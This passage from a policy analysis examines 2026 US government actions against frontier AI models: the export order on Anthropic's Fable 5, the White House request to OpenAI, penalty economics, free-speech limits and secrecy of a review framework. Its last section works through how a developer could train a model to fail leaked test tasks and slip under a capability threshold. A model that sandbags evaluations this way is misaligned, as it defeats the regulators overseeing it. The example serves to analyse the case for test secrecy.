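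Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. (The law firm represented a customer that sued over the order.)

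Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, engineers to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their tests. Anthropic had cooperated voluntarily on pre-release testing for almost two years, but it must now cooperate on future releases to keep its models on sale.

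### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a specified export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce has fairly often sent such letters to American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A public rule often follows those letters. They concern particular customers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

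Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce administers under the Act. It lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

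Both provisions concern exports and similar transfers. Neither helps the government unless a foreigner who uses Fable 5 is receiving one.

A "deemed export" takes place inside the country. If an Indian engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle reads a controlled chip design, the law treats whoever showed it to her as having exported the design to India. (US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.) But the rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. When someone types a question into Fable 5, they get an answer, while the weights and code stay on the company's servers.

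Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

| What counts as the export | Who would be affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Answers that help someone build or use a controlled item, such as a cyberweapon | Foreign users who get such answers | The letter named no controlled items |
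| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Commerce has not treated remote access as an export |

The letter covered all foreign access to the models, so the government has to defend the broadest of these controls, which its own past guidance makes difficult. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the department's website in late June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce explained, when it revised its rules in 2016, that potential access to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology.

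In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. The vote suggests that the House thought Commerce lacked this power, but it is weaker evidence than the department's own opinions because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove a doubt.

The government's best argument rests on distillation, which trains one model using only another's answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this with its models. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, the old opinions about cloud software seem out of date, because nobody could rebuild an accounting program just by using it. The regulations also define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and some of Fable 5's answers might fit that definition. There is also a practical case for the worldwide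 scope, since a Chinese or Russian agent could easily evade a ban limited to users in those two countries by opening an account from almost anywhere else.

These are good reasons for Congress to give Commerce the power, but they are less convincing as a reading of the existing rules. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though a determined programmer can reverse-engineer one into something like its source code. And the need for a worldwide ban doesn't show that a provision about named countries authorises one.

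Lawyers disagreed about the order's chances in court. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote before the letter became public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Commerce could probably require a licence before foreign employees handle the weights, but its claim to control ordinary users looks weak.

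On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before treating the models as an emerging technology. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains twelve such questions. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He explained that is-informed letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). That may be a sufficient answer for the military-intelligence rule, but it doesn't address the separate process that the House members said the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies.

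No court has ruled on the legality of the export order. Legion LegalTech, which builds litigation software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Legion dropped its case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore use the same legal theory against another company, which would have no ruling to rely on.

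### The request to OpenAI

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, traces the request to two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

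OpenAI opened the preview to around 20 companies on 26 June, after Altman had told staff that officials would approve each customer. The restriction covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described one of them, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. If the two models were also similar in hacking ability, restricting Terra provided no extra protection.

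OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because the process kept the best tools from the people defending computer systems, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. It complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a full launch, and it released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. Neither side has published what OpenAI had to show before the limits ended.

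CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI and the administration both saw GPT-5.6 as "on par" with Mythos. Yet Anthropic got a legal order backed by criminal penalties, while OpenAI got a request. A reasonable explanation is that Fable 5 was already in public use and, officials say, Anthropic refused to withdraw it, whereas OpenAI agreed before launch. On that account, the government is at least following a pattern of asking first and giving orders only after a refusal. Kessler came close to describing that pattern in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Executive Order 14409.

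A request was easier on OpenAI than an order would have been, but it is harder for outsiders to examine. Lutnick had to put his legal grounds in a letter, which reporters obtained and lawyers criticized in detail. The White House offices' request to OpenAI came with no published document that a customer, a court or a member of Congress could check in the same way.

### Fast, and fitted to the facts

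Jassy spoke to Bessent on a Thursday, and the models were offline by Friday night. An agency could not have written a new regulation that quickly.

Officials can also respond to facts that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. A compute threshold can't reflect a newly discovered weakness in one model's safeguards, or a suspicion about one of its customers. The 26 June exemption was similarly specific, since it restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations that defend critical infrastructure while Anthropic was still working on Fable 5.

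The earlier formula for blocking a model, p > B/(B + D), helps show when quick action makes sense. B is the benefit users lose while the model is off, which is fairly small if the suspension is short. D is the harm the suspension prevents, excluding any harm attackers could do with other models. If D is nine times B, as in the earlier example, a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify a suspension. But if other models already make eight-ninths of that harm possible, D falls to the same size as B, and officials should wait until danger is more likely than not.

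Much of the dispute between Anthropic and the government is about how to judge a model's risk. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (D. Hoefer, 2026) contrasts an incremental-risk approach, which asks what a model adds to the tools attackers already have, with a capability-based approach, which treats a sensitive ability as enough reason to intervene. Anthropic took the first position. Hoefer thinks the second is harder to dismiss than its critics admit, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. This argument is strong when applied to open-weight models. It is weaker for a model like Fable 5, which its developer can switch off, though a week of access may be enough for someone to steal data or distil part of the model.

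Hoefer also notes that the capability-based approach is easier to apply. Officials need to examine only one model, whereas the incremental approach requires them to know what every other model can do. An agency in a hurry will probably favour the easier test and restrict more models than it needs to.

### Notice, consistency, reasons and appeal

Anthropic got little warning and its customers got none. With a week's notice, Anthropic might have found a way to verify American users and keep serving them. Officials had known about the launch beforehand, so telling them earlier would not have avoided the problem.

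The government was also inconsistent. An official told Axios in mid-June that other companies' models did not threaten national security because none surpassed Mythos. Within two weeks, the White House was restricting one of OpenAI's models. Meanwhile, the models that could match the results in Amazon's report stayed on sale. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undermines safety as well as governance.

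Inconsistency also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. The administration's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models began months before the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In August a federal judge ruled that some of the Pentagon's earlier measures had violated the company's constitutional rights, although an appeals court upheld a separate designation in September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). This does not prove that the export order was a punishment. The NSA's worries about Mythos and the later request to OpenAI, a company on better terms with Trump, suggest that officials were genuinely alarmed. But when the government states no standard, a developer that loses its main product has good reason to suspect punishment.

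The government has never published a full explanation. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for the original order must have depended on something else that the public still doesn't know about.

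The worst gap is in the appeal process. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but it gave Anthropic no deadline for a decision and no hearing at which to dispute the facts. The 2018 Act also exempts export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a company has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Such a case takes months, so a government that lifts its order after 18 days may never have to defend it in court.

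Congress could fix much of this without giving up speed. One way is the emergency orders in the original FRONTIER Act, which come with written findings and a fast hearing. Officials also need milder options. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticizes the government for having no standard process for judging security risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds them. The government might, for instance, have given Anthropic five days to improve its filter.

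To make remedies proportionate, officials need a way to measure severity, and the industry had none in June. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much it adds beyond what existing tools offer, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Officials could attach a response to each range of scores, from a private warning to a shutdown. They would need to do the scoring themselves, because a developer will tend to underrate problems in its own product.

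At a hearing, Kessler described the June order as a step towards objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). That would fit the pattern of is-informed letters, which often lead to public rules. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could set such standards by adding models with specified technical characteristics to an existing temporary category of controlled items, so that every developer would know which models were covered. At the same hearing, though, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

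### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy had taken similar action three years earlier. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. In its published reasons, the Garante said that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also said that ChatGPT gave out false information about people. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy the next day.

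Less than two weeks later the Garante published a list of changes it wanted, most of them by 30 April. OpenAI made enough of them to reopen ChatGPT on 28 April. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

Italian users lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks, longer than Fable 5's users were cut off, and OpenAI had no more warning than Anthropic did. In other respects the Italian order was better. It was based on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law, which applies to every company that handles Europeans' data and which the Garante also used against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. OpenAI could read its duties in a public statute and had 30 days to challenge the order in court. Because the order applied to people in Italy, whom a company can roughly identify by their internet addresses, ChatGPT stayed available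 in the rest of the world. Commerce restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check.

A general law did not make the result predictable, however. Every other data protection authority in the EU enforced the same law, and none of them blocked ChatGPT. The Garante also had to treat the problem as a privacy issue. It would have had much less to object to in a chatbot that could hack into banks but had clear privacy notices and a proper age check.

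## Enforcement: legal limits, penalties and reach

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of a letter that threatened criminal penalties. A developer that breaks California's frontier law risks at most $1 million per violation. A company that weighs only costs and gains will comply when

p × F + R > G

Here p is the chance that the government catches and punishes the company, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by releasing the model anyway. R is everything else it loses by refusing, such as customers, staff or government contracts.

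### Fines measured in minutes

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the state's maximum penalty. It applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement that SB 53 prohibits, or breaks its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. New York's legislature originally wanted $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amended RAISE Act cuts those figures to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), written before the final amendment, says courts can also order a company to comply. The EU can fine a model provider 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

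For scale, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported.

| Instrument | Heaviest sanction for refusing | Scale against Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 8 minutes, then 23 |
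| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw the model | 11 days, plus lost European sales |
| China's filing rule | Suspension of the service | All the service's sales in China |
| Original FRONTIER Act (bill) | Suspension for up to 135 days | Up to 135 days of the model's sales |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act (bills) | The government blocks the model | All the model's sales while blocked |
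| Export-control letter | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals, plus fines | No equivalent |
| Executive Order 14409 and the September accord | None of their own | None |

Revenue is only a rough stand-in for G. A company that postpones a release keeps selling its older models, and some of the new model's sales are only delayed. Revenue also isn't profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. But a company that gets ahead of its rivals may win investors and long contracts worth more than the first weeks' sales.

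Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests its framework promises. Even if California were certain to fine it $1 million for one violation, the fine would deter it only if its other losses exceeded $99 million. The state could allege several violations, but the penalty section doesn't explain how to count them, and it would take 100 to match the gain. A European fine of $2 billion, about 3% of revenue over four quarters like Anthropic's latest, would deter the developer on its own if the chance of punishment were above 5%.

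The European fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it is smaller relative to current revenue for a company that is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A fine of three per cent of four such quarters would be $168 million, and Anthropic's revenue is now more than that each day.

Losing the right to sell a model generally costs a company far more than a fine. Anthropic's revenue over 135 days would be about $25 billion, so a suspension of that length would cost it about $5 billion if the model brought in a fifth of sales. If a company ignored a suspension and kept selling, the government would ask a court for an injunction. A judge can punish defiance of an injunction with rising daily fines or by jailing the executives responsible, which is a strong threat because they can't pass a jail term on to shareholders.

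### Is a model speech?

An American licensing law would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which make people get permission before they speak. A licensing law would make developers get permission before they release a model, so its constitutionality depends partly on whether releasing a model counts as speech.

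The leading precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government classed encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish the code or teach it openly. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. A Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed in 1999, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. Its ruling did not cover object code, the translated version that only a machine reads. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. *Bernstein* remains influential but binds no court.

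Later judges have mostly looked at what a program does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code but that its practical effects count in the government's favour. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Mark and Scher find the same pattern in cases about trading software and code for making untraceable guns. Some of these judges did not decide whether the code was speech, because they thought the government had a good enough reason to regulate it either way.

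The law may treat the parts of a model differently. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write, read and discuss them much as Bernstein's colleagues did with his code. They don't expect protection for weights, because people don't communicate ideas through a trillion numbers, and those numbers instruct a machine, like object code.

The best argument on the other side is that a language model's function is to produce expression. Nobody can separate the weights that produce expression from the rest, as an architect can separate a skyscraper's decoration from its lift shafts. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) and four other groups argued in a court brief that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about a model's design and safeguards. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026)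 is more tentative, but observes that models like Claude are "in a sense built out of expression", including the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's values. These arguments seem strong against an official who wants to change a model's opinions, but are much weaker against one who wants to know whether the model can hack into a power station.

Mark and Scher think the text that people produce with a model is probably protected as their own speech, even if the model doesn't write quite what they meant. Readers also have rights, and in 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda even though the foreign senders had no speech rights themselves. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. Speech normally requires someone who intends to communicate, which is a problem for the view that outputs are protected, because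 a model working alone for hours may produce text that no person intended or foresaw.

### What a licensing law would need

Even if release counts as speech, a licensing law could be constitutional. The legal standard would depend on whether the law regulates the content of speech. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen concerns content, so the government would have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is difficult but possible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid even peaceful training for designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. A test of whether a model can take over a computer looks more like a rule about conduct, so the government would face an easier standard. China's test for "core socialist values" would almost certainly fail in an American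 court.

Courts have required licensing schemes for speech to provide clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a judge, and to place the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. They require less when a rule is unrelated to content. The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 would have difficulty meeting the requirement for clear standards if review were compulsory.

The burden of proof is the most awkward of these for supporters of licensing, who want the developer to carry it. A careful statute could satisfy both sides by changing what the government has to prove. Congress could set a maximum acceptable risk, say a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and require the regulator to prove only that a model exceeds it. A flagged model with a 32% chance of being dangerous, as in the earlier example, would then stay off the market even though it was probably safe.

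Mark and Scher conclude that no agency could build a licensing system for AI without new legislation, because the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it makes rules of great economic or political importance. They think a well-designed law would probably survive a court challenge. That seems right for a law about cyber or biological capabilities, but less certain for a ban on publishing weights, since releasing weights looks more like ordinary publication.

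### When a request becomes coercion

Officials don't need a statute to make a request, but the law limits how they may ask. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for the young. The commission couldn't ban books or fine anyone. In its notices, it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and told them that it recommended prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this informal system was censorship.

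The Court applied the same principle unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. The Court held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment by using her power over insurers to punish the NRA's speech. New York has since chosen the same department to house the office that will oversee developers under the RAISE Act.

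Officials can still criticise a company and try to persuade it. To decide whether they have coerced it, judges look at the wording and tone of the request, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the request as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The White House's request to limit GPT-5.6 is hard to judge on these factors. Nobody has published its wording, and OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary. But the government had shut down a rival's model less than two weeks earlier, so OpenAI probably understood the possible consequences of refusing even if no official mentioned them.

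Even a clear threat might not have given OpenAI a good case. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, not business decisions in general. If releasing a model isn't speech, a company that gives in to pressure needs another argument, such as that officials had no legal power to do what they threatened. It also has to sue the government it is trying to placate. A company is in a stronger position if officials punish it for criticising them, as Anthropic accused the Pentagon of doing.

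### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The dispute began with two restrictions in Anthropic's terms for military customers, which barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a potential source of sabotage or spying. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February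 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

Anthropic estimated that these measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, thousands of times California's maximum fine for a single violation. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. This potential loss of revenue is R in the compliance condition, and the government was able to make it far larger than any F in the state laws.

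The Pentagon based the designation on two statutes that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic had no access to it once the military had installed it. The government's remaining claim was that the Pentagon couldn't trust the company, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. She cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that a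 contract dispute involves no protected speech.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Two of the three judges upheld the designation on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On the First Amendment, the court found that the designation stemmed from the company's refusal of contract terms, not its speech,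 according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

The judges also disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to include any skilful control, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could turn ordinary licence terms into a security risk. Henderson's reading seems better, because the other verbs describe attacks and Lin had found that Anthropic had no technical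 means of enforcing its restrictions on the military.

The courts' rulings conflict partly because the two statutes differ. The one before Lin refers to the risk from an "adversary", while the 2018 law refers to "any person". But both courts also considered the government's reasons for acting during the same few weeks, and they reached different conclusions.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction.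 Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban, but for now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions, while the officials who restricted Fable 5 three months later wanted stronger safeguards. Government contracts give officials leverage to seek either, so the Pentagon dispute is relevant to every request about a model's release, even though it was not about a release. A licensing law would at least state in advance what officials could demand.

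### Models out of reach

All these sanctions depend on the government being able to find and punish the developer. The laws can cover foreign companies, since the RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market. But a fine has little effect on a company with no local staff, assets or paying customers. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data anyway. A government that can't punish the developer has to rely on companies within its reach, such as app stores, cloud providers and payment firms.

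Controls are even harder to enforce on open-weight models, because officials can order a website to delete the files but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The government faced a similar problem in 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then printed much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. A single upload of a model's weights is likewise enough to defeat a later order.

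A government that wants to control an open-weight model therefore has to act before its release, when the free-speech objection is strongest. It also needs jurisdiction over the developer. When a Chinese laboratory posts a model's weights, neither China's filing rule nor American law appears to require approval. An American licensing law could punish a US company that built a product on the model without permission, but it would do little about a criminal who ran the model at home.

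Licensing won't stop someone from stealing model weights, so the law has to make developers protect them. California requires developers to report stolen weights only in "harmful" cases, as JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* notes, although a warning would be most useful before any harm is done. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the cost of protecting weights against a hostile state. A licence that depended on passing a security inspection before training would give developers a much stronger reason to spend the money.

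A company can also gain a great deal from a model it never releases. A developer that is refused a release licence loses sales but can still use the model to write its software and help design the next model, unless the law also covers internal use, as the original FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would. California's *SB 53* requires only confidential summaries of large developers' own risk assessments.

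The chance of detection, p, is also lowest for internal use, since customers and rivals can't see it. Suppose a company gains $100 million by skipping a safety check on a model that only its staff use, has nothing else to lose, and runs a 1% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to deter it. If a government examiner working in the building raised that chance to 50%, a penalty above $200 million would be enough.

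## What each instrument makes public

An examiner inside a company can tell the government what the company is doing. Customers, researchers and voters also need to judge what the government does with that knowledge. To do that, they must be able to see the rules, the evidence, and the decision with its reasons, and to challenge a decision they think is wrong. In the table, "outsider" means anyone other than the developer and the agency.

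| Instrument | Are the rules public? | Is the evidence public? | Is the decision public, with reasons? | Can an outsider challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, as proposed in the US | Yes | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Probably in court, if the decision harms them |
| China's filing rule | Yes | No | Names of approved services, without reasons | Unclear |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | The developer's own account, with redactions | The developer decides and explains itself | By complaint; only the Attorney General can sue |
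| EU AI Act | Yes | Most of it goes only to the AI Office | No decision against a model so far | By complaint to the AI Office |
| Voluntary commitments | Yes, in the company's words | Whatever the company publishes | Whatever the company publishes | Mostly through publicity |
| US review under Order 14409 | The order is; the framework and threshold are not | No | No | No |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | The statute is; the standard applied is not | No | The letter reached the press, with legal grounds but no evidence | In court, on narrow grounds |
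| White House request to OpenAI | No | No | OpenAI announced it; officials published no reasons | No practical way |

China is hard to classify because it is unusually open about its rules but not about its decisions. The published test rules are detailed enough for a researcher to check whether an approved chatbot still passes, but a company whose chatbot fails may never learn why.

In California, the public can read a developer's reasoning on a website. In the EU, the fuller account goes to the AI Office, and the public has to trust that someone there reads it critically.

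### The seven-page framework

When the White House finished its review framework at the start of August 2026, the tests and the threshold that makes a model "covered" were classified. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself was unclassified. An unnamed official said the White House still had no obligation to "broadcast" it to everyone. Officials had shown a draft to three leading developers and soon briefed others. TechRadar reported that Congress had not seen the text.

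On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. It used the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The group sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), it accuses the government of running a secret regulatory regime, but expressly excludes the classified tests and thresholds from its request.

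The request also covered GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House set up under the same order. The White House had not named the participating companies or published their terms. A senior official had said the project would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to lapse on 30 September, so legislators had to decide whether to renew it without having seen the programme's terms.

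On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but they wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly so that Congress could use them in drafting its own rules. They also objected that large companies knew the rules and smaller ones didn't.

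The government refused on 30 October to release information on its AI testing framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the 30 records it found, which total 60 pages and were all withheld in full. One is a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. No part of that document had appeared in public by early December 2026.

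The government cited three exemptions for the framework. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged internal documents such as drafts and legal advice.

Exemption 1 is difficult to reconcile with what officials said in August, though the document may contain a classified passage or may have been classified later. Exemption 5 fits another record on the list, a draft of the executive order from May, much better than it fits a finished text that officials had described to companies. The agencies also said they couldn't separate out any releasable part. That is hard to believe of all seven pages, since companies were still asking in September whom to contact about a review, and the answer is unlikely to endanger national security. But nobody outside the government can check this without reading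 the document.

### Letters and requests

Officials didn't publish Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic. The press made its text public, and lawyers who had been guessing at its legal basis could then argue about the actual provisions.

The leak didn't reveal the evidence. The government also hasn't published the names of the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, or the criteria for choosing them, as Protect Democracy points out. The Italian data protection authority published its reasons for acting against ChatGPT in 2023, so anyone could dispute them point by point. There may be no comparable document to leak about the White House's request to OpenAI. If legal orders attract lawsuits and hostile articles while informal requests don't, officials have a reason to prefer requests.

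### What secrecy protects

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. For the test questions, this is clearly right. Suppose a model is covered if it solves at least half of 200 hacking tasks, and a new model can solve 60% of them, or 120. Its developer learns 40 of the tasks and trains the model to fail those. It would have solved about 24 of the 40, so its score falls to

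120 − 24 = 96

That is 48%, and the model escapes review with its other skills intact, even though only a fifth of the test leaked. Publication could also make an honest developer's model look more dangerous than it is, because tasks posted online tend to end up in training data and the model may memorise the answers.

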